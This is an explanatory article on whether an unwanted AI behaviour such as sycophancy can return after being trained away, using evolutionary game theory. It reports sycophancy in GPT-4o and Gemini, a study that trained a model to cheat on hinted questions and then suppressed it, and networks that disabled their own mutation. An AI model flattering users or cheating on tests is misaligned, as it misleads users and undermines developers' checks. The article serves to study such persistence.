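# Can an eliminated AI behaviour return? Permanent extinction in the replicator equation compared with fine-tuning, distillation and open-weight forks

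## What it means to eliminate a behaviour from a population of AI systems

AI developers regularly train unwanted behaviours out of their models, and some of those behaviours later come back. Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how types of behaviour spread and die out in populations. In its standard model, the replicator equation, a behaviour that no member of the population shows any longer can never reappear. Whether this result carries over to AI depends a good deal on what "population" and "eliminated" mean, because people use both words loosely in discussing AI.

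A hypothetical company has a chatbot that comments on users' poems and sometimes praises weak ones. The company wants to eliminate this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy and which is common in real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates it with a chatbot that calls a haiku lovely without mentioning that its syllable count is wrong.

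### Variants, shares and payoffs

In evolutionary game theory, a population is a large collection of individuals, each following one behaviour from a fixed list. A behaviour on the list is a variant (game theorists usually say "strategy"). For the poetry chatbot, the individuals can be its replies to weak poems, and three variants cover them well enough. Flattering replies praise the poem, frank replies name its faults, and evasive replies avoid judgement. The share of variant i, written x_i, is the fraction of the population that shows it. If 60 of every 100 replies flatter, 30 are frank and 10 evade, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

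Classical game theory assumes a rational player who picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The evolutionary version doesn't need anyone to choose. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) describe populations whose members follow the variant they have, while variants with high payoffs spread through inheritance, learning, copying or even infection. A payoff therefore amounts to a rate of copying and doesn't measure whether the variant is good for anyone. Flattery, for example, may have a high payoff simply because users reward it. Payoffs can also change as variants become more or less common. Users may like praise while it is rare but tire of it once every poem gets it.

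*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea directly to AI. In its simulation, 512 users each choose and instruct an AI assistant. The assistants play games against one another, and users are then more likely to imitate those whose assistants scored higher. Through this imitation, some ways of setting up an assistant spread and others become rarer, even though the assistants don't reproduce biologically.

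With three variants, each possible state of the population is a point in a triangle. The corners represent populations that are all flattering, all frank or all evasive. The centre represents equal shares, and the chatbot with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 sits inside the triangle, nearest the flattering corner. As the shares change, the point moves. Mathematicians call this figure a simplex, the set of all states in which the shares are non-negative and add up to one. For four variants it is a tetrahedron, and for five or more it can't be drawn, but the same definition applies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses such a triangle for three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2, starting them in equal shares and plotting how selection would change the mixture from each point.

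The edge opposite the flattering corner contains the states with no flattering replies. It is a face of the simplex, a part of the boundary where at least one variant has a share of exactly zero. A variant with a share of zero is extinct. If one reply in a million flatters, the point lies inside the triangle, though on a drawing it would seem to lie on the edge. The variant is then only suppressed, which means that training or selection has made it rare but nobody has shown that its share is zero.

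### How developers make and change a language model

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The network computes a probability for each candidate for the next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the chatbot can praise a poem on Monday and criticise the same poem on Tuesday. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units act on one another. Developers change the chatbot's flattery by changing these weights, mostly through training, because there is no line of code for flattery that they could delete.

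In pretraining, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses the examples. The poetry company, for instance, might collect a thousand weak poems, write a frank comment on each, and train the model to produce similar comments. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text and the developer scores it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This is close to selection, with reward in place of payoff and the probability of a kind of response in place of its population share.

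When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

However, sycophancy can appear before a model is trained on reward signals. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy after successive training stages in families of open models. The base models were already sycophantic in how their replies framed the user's problem, while validation of the user rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning. A company that fixes one stage of its training may therefore leave another source of sycophancy in place.

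Developers can also train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can require little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. If the teacher flatters users, some of those examples may contain flattery.

A company also chooses whether to keep a model's weights on its own servers and let users reach the model only through an app, or to publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. A modified copy that someone maintains separately is a fork. With closed weights, the company can correct the model for every user at once. After an open release, it cannot recall the copies or make their holders install an update.

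### Three populations

Removing flattery "from the AI" can mean removing it from one model's replies, from the series of models one company releases, or from all the models people use.

Within one model, the members of the population are its possible replies, and the share of flattery is the probability of a flattering reply. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* defines the support, a game theory term, as the set of variants with a share above zero. The share of flattery is defined only for a specified set of requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found some in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). The invented chatbot could likewise flatter hardly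 any poets but many people who ask about their marriages.

A company's successive models form a much smaller population, and users meet only the latest few of them. Here a behaviour can fade and return without ever having been absent. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1, the best score, to 5. Without any special instruction against it, the average rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. The best model of generation 3.0 then averaged 1.42 over all test conditions, practically the same as the 1.43 of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These scores need some caution, because the main judge was itself a Gemini model, and the very one that came out best. (When Keough had an outside model rate a sample, the Gemini judge turned out to be the stricter of the two.)

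Developers can also replace an AI system with a saved earlier version, which is not possible with animals. In April 2025, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o three days after it finished rolling out an update that made the model flattering.

The population of all models in use is far larger and harder to count. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and traced which models descend from which. One IBM base model had 146 recorded derivatives in a family tree spanning five generations. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines such a tree as having a pretrained model at its root, with every other model fine-tuned from exactly one parent. The definition assumes that no model is missing,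 which can hardly be true of a real count because people also keep private copies.

A behaviour's share of the population depends on what is counted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them were sycophantic on average, with no significant trend since 2024. By number of models, sycophancy had a share of 100%, although Anthropic's figures suggest that most conversations with a given model may be free of it. One could also weight each model by its number of users, so that a popular chatbot counts for more than a rarely used fork.

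Suppose the poetry company published the weights of last year's version and has since trained this year's version to be frank. Flattery may be gone from the new model's replies and from everything the company now sells, but it remains in every fork of the old version that nobody has retrained.

### Three meanings of "eliminated"

Even once the population is specified, "eliminated" can mean stronger or weaker things. The weakest meaning is that nobody observes the behaviour any more. Suppose the company's testers submit 1,000 weak poems to the new version and see no flattering reply. If the true rate were one in 10,000, they would still get that result about nine times in ten, and at a million poems a day the chatbot would flatter about a hundred users daily. Testers can also miss a behaviour because they aren't measuring it. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked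 good, but none of the checks it ran before launch specifically tracked sycophancy.

"Eliminated" can also mean that the behaviour has become very improbable. This is a claim about the share itself, and good evidence for it takes many trials on requests that are likely to provoke the behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints towards a wrong answer, and then tried to train the cheating away. On questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, a hint made it switch to the planted answer 70.3% of the time after the training in cheating and 2.0% after the most effective remedy. The rate had been 26.1% before the training in cheating, so the remedy pushed the habit well below where it started but did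 not remove it entirely. They also measure separately how well the suppression holds when someone trains the model further, since a rate of 2.0% today could still be followed by a much higher one.

In the strictest sense, a behaviour has been eliminated if it cannot return without new information from outside the population, such as fresh examples of flattering comments or a copy of the old model, however long copying and selection continue. A share of exactly zero in the replicator equation meets this standard. It is far harder to establish for language models. Machine "unlearning" aims at something close to it for dangerous capabilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that doing this robustly has so far been difficult. Developers can instead keep unwanted material out of the training data. The report finds that this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge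 than for narrow behaviours, and flattery would be hard to filter out because so much human writing contains it.

Whether something counts as "outside" depends on which population is meant. An archived copy of the flattering chatbot on the company's own disk is new information relative to the current model, because it has no effect on that model's weights, but it already belongs to the population of all stored models. Even if the company could prove that its current model had no trace of flattery left, an employee could bring the flattering chatbot back into service by restoring the archived file.

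### The question and the two cases

The case for permanence rests on the replicator equation, in which a variant grows only through copies of members that already show it, so a share of zero stays zero. If training can bring the share of a behaviour such as flattery to zero, and later models inherit only from what is present, the behaviour should stay gone without further intervention. The case for return rests partly on related mathematical models, in which variants can also appear through mutation (error or chance) or through innovation, when an unused variant would be the best response. There is also evidence from AI systems, where behaviours that developers had trained away have reappeared after further fine-tuning, through training on another model's outputs, and in copies that other people held. The replicator theorem was not about AI, and it can be correct even if eliminated AI behaviours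 return. The disagreement is over whether its assumptions hold for AI systems: whether a suppressed behaviour is absent from a model or only rare, whether suppression survives more training, whether behaviours pass to new models through data, and whether stored copies and forks preserve what developers removed.

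## The case that elimination is permanent

If a behaviour spreads only by copying and no member of the population still shows it, it can't come back, no matter how well it would do or how long the population keeps changing. This holds whether the last example disappeared through competition, bad luck or deliberate deletion. The replicator equation formalises this argument. But under the same equation, a behaviour can recover from any share above zero, even one far too small for testers to detect.

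### The equation and its solution

Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, although, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, it had already turned up in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. For each variant i it is

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_avg)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of variant i changes. On the right, f_i is the payoff of variant i, and f_avg is the population's average payoff, weighted by share. Suppose the poetry chatbot's flattering, frank and evasive replies have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The average payoff is 2.5, so the share of flattering replies grows by 0.6 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.3 per unit of time, while the frank and evasive shares each shrink by 0.15. The gains and losses cancel, so the shares still add up to one.

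Over any particular history of the population, the difference f_i − f_avg is some function of time, so the equation works like compound interest at a varying rate. Its solution is

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · exp( ∫₀ᵗ (f_i − f_avg) ds )

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. To check this, multiply x_i(t) by exp of minus the same integral. The derivative of that product is zero at every moment, so the product keeps its starting value, x_i(0).

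If a behaviour's initial share x_i(0) is zero, its share stays zero, because the solution multiplies x_i(0) by an exponential. Every face of the simplex is therefore forward-invariant, meaning that a population on a face stays on it. This is true whatever the payoffs are. If flattery were extinct and users came to crave it so much that its payoff rose to 100 while every other behaviour had a payoff of 1, its share would change at a rate of 0 × (100 − 1) = 0.

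If x_i(0) is positive, the share stays positive at every finite time. Payoffs on the simplex are bounded, so the integral is finite and its exponential is positive, however small. The interior of the simplex, where every variant is present, is therefore also forward-invariant.

This second result makes the first harder to apply. Selection of this kind can never make a variant extinct, so something else must eliminate the variant before selection can keep it extinct.

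### Why copying keeps unused variants unused

Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derives the replicator equation from what individuals do. Each member of a population occasionally gets a chance to change its behaviour, and observes one other member at random. If the other member's payoff is higher, it switches to that member's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Otherwise it keeps its own.

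Under this rule, members move from the worse to the better of any two variants i and j at a rate of x_i · x_j times the payoff gap. Summing the gains and losses of variant i against all the others gives x_i times the sum of x_j (f_i − f_j). Since the shares add up to one, that sum equals f_i − f_avg, which gives the replicator equation. The factor x_i is the probability that a member observed at random shows variant i. When no member shows it, that probability is zero, so nobody compares their payoff with that of variant i.

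Biologists can describe the same process with births and deaths instead of copying. When an individual dies, the offspring of another takes its place, so a variant with no living members has no offspring.

This result doesn't depend on exactly how payoffs turn into copying. Hofbauer and Sigmund write the most general imitation dynamics as dx_i/dt = x_i · g_i(x), where the functions g_i can be any well-behaved growth rates that keep the shares adding up to one. The solution is the same with g_i in place of the payoff difference, and the faces are again invariant. A behaviour with a share of zero would therefore stay at zero even if a developer misjudged which behaviours users reward, or if users copied foolishly. The result does depend on the factor x_i, which is absent from rules under which members pick from a list of all possible variants, including those that nobody uses.

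### How losing variants die out

So far the equation has only described what happens once a share is zero. How a share becomes small is easiest to see by comparing two variants directly. Dividing the solution for variant i by the solution for variant j removes the average payoff, which is common to both. What remains is the log-ratio rule:

d/dt ln(x_i / x_j) = f_i − f_j

In the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two variants' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. Other variants affect this ratio only by changing that difference.

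A variant is strictly dominated if another variant earns more in every possible state of the population. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Sandholm's version, a cooperator earns 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 and 1 respectively. A defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in any mixture, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of e in each unit of time. This happens even though everyone would earn more in a population of cooperators than in one of defectors.

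In the general case, suppose variant j always earns more than variant i. The gap between their payoffs never falls below some fixed positive number ε, because payoffs vary continuously over a simplex that includes its boundary. The ratio x_i / x_j therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−εt), and x_i goes to zero. Akin proved this for the replicator equation in 1980, and Samuelson and Zhang, building on work by Nachbar, extended it in 1992 to all imitation dynamics in which variants with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2010, *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*).

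The theorem requires the population to start in the interior, with every variant present. If the dominating variant is missing, nothing drives out the dominated one. For example, if a company's chatbot never gives a frank reply, frankness can't displace flattery, even if users would prefer frank replies every time.

The other condition is the definition of "eliminated". *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) calls a strategy eliminated if its share tends to zero as time goes to infinity, so the share is still positive at any finite time. In terms of extinct and suppressed variants, the theorem describes a variant that is suppressed further and further but never goes extinct.

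It also holds under fewer imitation rules than the result that zero stays zero. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) studies populations in which members sometimes observe several others before choosing whom to imitate. Someone who meets four flatterers and one frank critic might consider the two styles equally often, even though only a fifth of the people they met were frank. Rules of this sort can favour rare variants enough for a strictly dominated one to survive indefinitely. But because they are still imitation rules, a style that nobody present shows is never considered.

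A similar difficulty arises when time moves in steps, as it does when a company releases one model after another. Viossat describes how a variant that the continuous version of the equation eliminates can survive in the discrete version if it loses to a mixture of other variants but to no single one of them. Even in the discrete version, though, each new share is a multiple of the old one, so a share of zero stays at zero. This result therefore holds under a wider range of conditions than the theorems about how variants die out.

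### A worked example

Suppose flattery and frankness are the only two variants, each starts with a share of one half, and frankness has a payoff 0.5 higher. Under the log-ratio rule, the logarithm of flattery's odds (its share divided by that of frankness) falls by 0.5 per unit of time. After 20 units it has fallen from 0 to −10, so the odds are exp(−10), or about 0.000045.

If the payoffs then reverse, so that flattery earns 0.5 more, the logarithm rises as fast as it fell, and the two variants are equally common after 20 more units. After another 20 units, flattery leads by about 22,000 to one. If flattery's share had been exactly zero when the payoffs reversed, it would have stayed at zero.

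| Time | Flattery's odds | Expected number among 10,000 | Number if the share is zero from time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 67 | 67 |
| 20 (payoffs reverse) | 0.000045 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.0067 | 67 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 5,000 | 0 |

An observer at time 20 could hardly tell the two histories apart. A sample of 1,000 replies would contain no flattery about 96% of the time in the first history and always in the second. By time 40, half of all replies in the first history contain flattery, while the second still has none.

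The 0.45 flatterers in the third column must be read as an average, since a population of 10,000 individuals can only contain a whole number of them. If the survivors were scattered independently, the chance that none was left at time 20 would be about 64%. The real chance is probably higher, because copies of the same survivor come in clusters, and for a given average, clustering makes it more likely that there are none at all. If the payoffs had stayed the same for ten more units of time, the expected number would have dropped to 0.003, and flattery would almost certainly have been gone.

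Population size makes little difference to the timing. With a gap of 0.5, the expected number of flatterers falls to one after about 18 units of time in a population of 10,000. In a population of a million, which is a hundred times larger, this takes about 28 units.

### Loss by chance in finite populations

A variant can therefore reach zero in a finite population, which the replicator equation does not allow. The best-known model of a finite population is the Moran process, proposed by the statistician Patrick Moran in 1958. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces and its copy replaces an individual that dies. Every individual is equally likely to die, but those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce.

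Once there are no flatterers, the probability that one will appear is zero, because none are left to reproduce. Mathematicians call such a state absorbing. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) attributes this to the lack of mutation in the process.

In such a population, the loss of variants is certain as well as permanent. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) states that, with probability 1, the whole population becomes a single type in finite time. That type isn't always the fittest. If all types do equally well, a type with k of the N individuals takes over with probability k/N and dies out otherwise. A single individual with a constant 10% reproductive advantage has a better chance of taking over, but in a large population its line still dies out about ten times in eleven.

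Chance can eliminate flattery once training has made it rare, but it can also eliminate a useful behaviour that has only just appeared, so a developer can't rely on it to remove only unwanted behaviours. Either loss is permanent as long as copying is the only way to acquire a behaviour.

The replicator equation and the Moran process agree closely for large populations, even though no variant ever dies out in finite time under the equation, while all but one must die out in the Moran process. According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, the Moran process turns into a replicator equation as the population size goes to infinity with the strength of selection held fixed. Sandholm gives a more general result, known as Kurtz's theorem. For any finite stretch of time and any margin of error, the variants' shares of a large enough population will almost certainly stay within that margin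 of the path that the equation predicts.

The theorem allows for extinction for two reasons. It applies only over a finite stretch of time, and a margin of error of, say, 0.001 cannot distinguish a share of 0.000045 from zero. That difference is negligible for most purposes, but it determines whether a behaviour can return.

Loss by chance has a close parallel in text that language models write. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses a loop in which a simple statistical model learns from a body of text, replaces part of it with new text, and learns again from the result. Each round draws a finite sample, so a rare word may be missing by chance, and the model then has no example to learn from. If two forms are equally good, such as two spellings of a word, a form with k of the M occurrences eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, so a spelling that makes up 5%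 of the occurrences has a 95% chance of vanishing. Replacing less of the text in each round delays the loss without changing these odds.

Phrases disappear from this loop sooner than single words, and longer phrases disappear sooner than shorter ones. This supports the case that elimination is permanent for any behaviour that depends on an elaborate pattern of text. But unlike a neural network, the model in this analysis is a table of word sequences, in which a missing sequence can have a count of exactly zero.

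### Near-extinction and return in rock-paper-scissors

A variant's payoff can also depend on which other variants are common, and the population may then cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win have payoff w, a loss −l and a tie 0. When nearly everyone plays rock, paper does well and spreads. Scissors then spread because they beat paper, and rock returns because it beats scissors.

The replicator equation makes it possible to calculate how close each strategy comes to disappearing. Let P be the product of the three shares. Adding the growth rates of the three strategies gives

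d/dt ln P = (w − l)(1 − 3q)

where q is the sum of the products of the shares taken two at a time. It is at most one third, and it reaches that value only when all three shares are equal. If wins and losses are the same size, then, the right-hand side is zero and P never changes. The population travels round a closed loop for ever.

If such a population starts with 98% rock, 1% paper and 1% scissors, the product of the three shares is 0.000098. Because that product stays constant, rock falls from 98% of the population to about 0.04%, or one member in 2,500, and then returns to 98%. Paper and scissors go through the same swing in turn. Each strategy recovers from its own surviving members, without mutation or reintroduction, once the competitor that had been beating it becomes rare.

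If a loss subtracts more from a strategy's payoff than a win adds, P shrinks towards zero. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, every path that doesn't start exactly at the centre then spirals outwards towards the triangle's boundary, passing close to one corner after another. Each share's low point gets lower on every circuit and comes arbitrarily close to zero, but the share still recovers each time. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the path spirals inwards and the three shares settle at one third each.

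A strategy can die out when few players use it. At the low point of the closed loop, a strategy would have about four players in a population of 10,000 and an expected 0.4 in a population of 1,000. If the last scissors player disappears at that point, nothing beats paper, so paper displaces rock and takes over the population. Scissors would then win every game, but there is no scissors player left for others to copy.

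The cycle shows that a behaviour can become rare without being permanently eliminated. A developer who measured rock at its lowest point would see that it had fallen from near-universal use to one case in 2,500, and might well report it as eliminated. But the payoffs that caused the decline change as the population changes, so the decline can reverse.

### Which AI systems fit the assumptions

The case for permanence applies most directly to a collection of finished models that spread only as exact copies. For example, several firms might run chatbots from a shared stock of model files. They make more copies of the files that perform well and delete those that don't, but nobody trains any model further, builds a new one from existing outputs, or keeps an archive. Each copy is an individual in this population, and each type of file is a variant. When a firm deletes the last copy of a file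 that produces a distinctive kind of flattery, that type of file is extinct. Flattery itself would be extinct only if no remaining file could produce it.

Hintze (2026) makes the same point from biology in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, which compares ways a language model might reproduce. Copying the weights file takes few resources and produces identical copies, so a model that spreads this way replicates but cannot evolve, because selection has no variation to act on.

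Hintze also found that exact copying can arise through selection. In one experiment, the weights of very small networks encoded a line of code that copied those weights and changed a few of them at random. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out from harmful changes. Twelve populations survived in a way Hintze had not planned. Random changes had turned the part of the code that caused mutations into a comment, which a computer skips, so every later copy was perfect. These perfect copiers took over because none of their offspring carried a fatal error.

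This partly supports the idea that populations can settle into the conditions the theorem requires, though the networks were tiny and only reproduced and performed a simple task. Real collections of language models are rarely so static. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face consist of models that people copied and then altered.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) also applies the equation to choices that people make about AI. It models a population of users, who choose whether to adopt AI systems and how often to check them, and a population of developers, who choose whether to build safe systems at extra cost or unsafe ones at the risk of a penalty. Each population follows its own replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the mix of strategies in the other.

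In one set of simulations, all strategies started with equal shares and the penalty was lower than the cost of safety. When the cost of checking was low, all developers soon built safe systems. At a medium cost, safe development rose almost to 100%, fell nearly to zero as users stopped checking, and then recovered as more watchful users spread. Strategies in rock-paper-scissors nearly die out and return in the same way. At a high cost, safe development dropped sharply and stayed low, and most users stopped using AI.

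Bashir and colleagues list what the model leaves out. Within each population, everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else, regulators exist only as a fixed penalty, and users don't differ in how well they can check a system or in how much they know about past incidents. The list of strategies is short and fixed. For permanence, the most important simplification is that developers in the replicator version change course only by imitation. If every developer built unsafe systems, none could ever switch back to safe ones, whereas a real company could adopt safe methods after reading a regulation, even with no competitor to copy. In the finite-population version, Bashir and colleagues added a small probability that a member switches strategy at random, because imitation alone would have left each population permanently stuck with whichever strategy took it over.

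## The case that eliminated variants return

In the replicator equation, a variant's growth rate contains its own share as a factor, and the proof that extinct variants stay extinct depends entirely on that factor. If even a small part of the growth rate lacks this factor, a variant with a share of zero can start to grow. This can happen when members copy one another imperfectly (mutation), when newcomers arrive from outside (immigration), or when members adopt a variant for its advantages even though nobody around them uses it (innovation).

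### Mutation

The replicator-mutator equation allows for copying errors. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, write it as

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j μ_ji − x_i f_avg

where μ_ji is the probability that a copy of variant j turns out as variant i. The sum counts the new members with variant i, whichever variant they came from, and the last term keeps the shares adding up to one. With perfect copying, only variant i itself contributes to the sum, which gives the replicator equation again. With imperfect copying, a variant with a share of zero has a positive growth rate as long as some variant that is reproducing occasionally turns into it.

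In *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) derive a simpler form for the case where selection and mutation are both weak. Errors then happen at a rate that doesn't depend on payoffs, so the effects of selection and mutation add together.

Suppose the poetry chatbot gives only frank and flattering replies, and flattery has a share of x and a payoff lower by s. Selection then removes flattery at a rate of s·x(1 − x). If frank replies turn into flattering ones at a rate m, and never the other way round, mutation adds m(1 − x). Together these give

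dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − s·x)

Flattery's share of replies grows when it is below m/s and shrinks when it is above. With m = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the share settles at 0.002, or 0.2% of replies, even if it starts at exactly zero. From zero, it gets halfway there in about 1.4 units of time.

If the payoffs then reverse, so that flattery earns 0.5 more, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − x)(m + s·x), and flattery rises from 0.2% to half of all replies in about 11 time units. If the company had deleted every flattering reply at the moment of the reversal, flattery would never return under the replicator equation, but with mutation the deletion would only delay the halfway point by 1.4 time units.

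Mutation in both directions changes little. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) uses an equation with such mutation, and with the numbers above, flattery again stays at almost exactly 0.2%. After a reversal, however, flattery rises only to 99.8%, because some flattering replies keep mutating into frank ones.

More accurate copying does little to delay flattery's return. If the company cuts the mutation rate to a tenth, flattery settles at a tenth of its former level but takes only about 4.6 units longer to return to one half. Even at a mutation rate of one in a billion, the equation predicts that flattery will reach one half about 39 units after the reversal.

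That last prediction isn't literally true for a population of modest size. With 10,000 members and a mutation rate of one in a billion, the comeback in the equation starts from a fifty-thousandth of a flatterer. In a real population, a flatterer would appear by error about once in 100,000 units of time, and no comeback could begin before then. Elimination can therefore still be permanent in practice if the product of the population size, the mutation rate and the length of time is much less than one. A developer who wanted to rely on this would need to know that the mutation rate was very low.

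Izquierdo and Izquierdo stress the difference between no mutation and arbitrarily rare mutation. Real populations are unlikely to have any property of the replicator equation that disappears with the slightest mutation. Permanent extinction is one such property, because even rare mutation brings eliminated variants back. Rare mutation still leaves strictly dominated variants suppressed, at least where the population comes to rest, because their share there approaches zero as the mutation rate does.

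A suppressed variant can also affect the population while it is still rare. In one of Izquierdo and Izquierdo's examples, two variants do equally well except against a third, which is dominated. Without mutation, any mixture of the first two stays unchanged. Suppose the mutation rate is one in 10,000, and the first variant's payoff against the third is 0.99 while the second's is 0.01. By their formula, the first then makes up about 91% of the population, or 9% if those two payoffs are swapped. Payoffs against the third variant make this difference even though its share of the population is about 0.03%.

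Nor does mutation always leave the returning variant rare. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, P, the product of the three shares, no longer stays constant once there is mutation. If mutation happens at a rate M, with all three strategies equally likely as the result, then

d/dt ln P = M( (1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + 1/x_3)/3 − 3 )

The right-hand side is positive unless all three shares are equal, so P rises to its maximum and the population settles at one third each. A strategy that had been absent would end up with a third of the population. Bauer and colleagues study the same stabilising effect in games between several populations, where it occurs only in some games.

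The errors that bring back an unwanted behaviour can also bring back a useful one. *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments* (Mehta, Piliouras and colleagues, 2015) models a species with two genes in an environment that changes at random, where each type of individual would die out in at least one environment. Without mutation, selection eventually makes every individual the same type, and the species dies out with probability one because an environment that type can't survive eventually arrives. With mutation, the species has a positive chance of surviving in the long run, because other types keep appearing and those suited to the current environment multiply quickly.

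### Immigration

A variant can also come back from outside the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a constant inflow ε of each of the n variants:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_avg − nε) + ε

The term −nε offsets the inflow by reducing every share in proportion to its size. If variant i is absent, its share grows at the rate ε, whatever its payoff. The inflow therefore moves every state on the boundary of the simplex into the interior, so no face is forward-invariant any more. Hofbauer and Sigmund wrote the equation for a different purpose, to prove that every game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a state in which no member could get a higher payoff by switching.

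With two variants, this is the same equation as for mutation in both directions, with ε in place of the mutation rate. Someone who only watched the shares could not tell whether flattery had come back through copying errors or from outside. The difference matters to a company trying to keep flattery out, because more accurate copying reduces mutation but not immigration. Immigration is also the only one of the three processes compatible with the strictest meaning of "eliminated".

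A variant that arrives doesn't necessarily spread. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe games in which selection removes a newcomer unless its initial share exceeds an "invasion barrier". For instance, users might dislike flattery from a usually frank chatbot but enjoy it once they are used to it. Suppose flattery's payoff advantage is 5(x − 0.1), where x is the share of replies that flatter. The advantage is −0.5 when no replies flatter and positive when more than 10% do. If flattery suddenly appears in 5% of replies, it declines again, but if it appears in 15%, it takes over.

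A large enough constant inflow can get past this barrier. At ε = 0.001, flattery stays near 0.2% indefinitely. Once ε exceeds about 0.013, immigrants arrive faster than selection can remove them, and flattery climbs past 10% and then spreads by itself. In a case like this, a company would only have to keep immigration below the critical level, not stop it entirely. But it might get little warning, since flattery's share remains below 10% right up to that level.

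### Innovation

Mutation and immigration bring variants back regardless of payoff, while innovation brings them back because their payoff would be high. Hofbauer and Sandholm define innovation as a condition on the rule by which members switch variants. The condition applies when the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and some unused variant is a best response, meaning that no other variant would currently have a higher payoff. The share of that variant must then start to grow.

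The replicator equation fails this test, because members consider only what they see others doing. Two well-known alternatives pass it. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash (BNN) dynamics, which date from 1950, a member considers any variant on the list and may switch to it if it would earn more than the population's average. Under the Smith dynamics of 1984, a member compares the variant with its own current payoff, and the comparison covers all strategies, "used or not", as *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) describes it. The formulas are

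BNN: dx_i/dt = [f_i − f_avg]₊ − x_i Σ_j [f_j − f_avg]₊

Smith: dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j [f_i − f_j]₊ − x_i Σ_j [f_j − f_i]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. When x_i is zero, the second part of each formula vanishes and the first may not.

Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are frank, with a payoff of 3, and half are evasive, with a payoff of 1. The average payoff is 2, and flattery is extinct. For three possible payoffs to flattery, the table gives the initial growth rate of its share.

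| Rule | Who may switch to flattery | Payoff 4 | Payoff 2.5 | Payoff 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BNN | Anyone, if flattery would beat the average | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smith | Those who now earn less than flattery would | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At a payoff of 4, flattery is the best response, so the innovation condition requires it to enter. At 2.5 or 1.5, it would do worse than frankness and the condition does not apply, but flattery still enters under the Smith dynamics because evasive members would gain by switching to it. Under these dynamics, an extinct variant can therefore return without being the best option, or even better than average.

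### The feeble twin

The Smith dynamics, the BNN dynamics and related dynamics can even keep a strictly dominated variant in use. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove this with a version of rock-paper-scissors.

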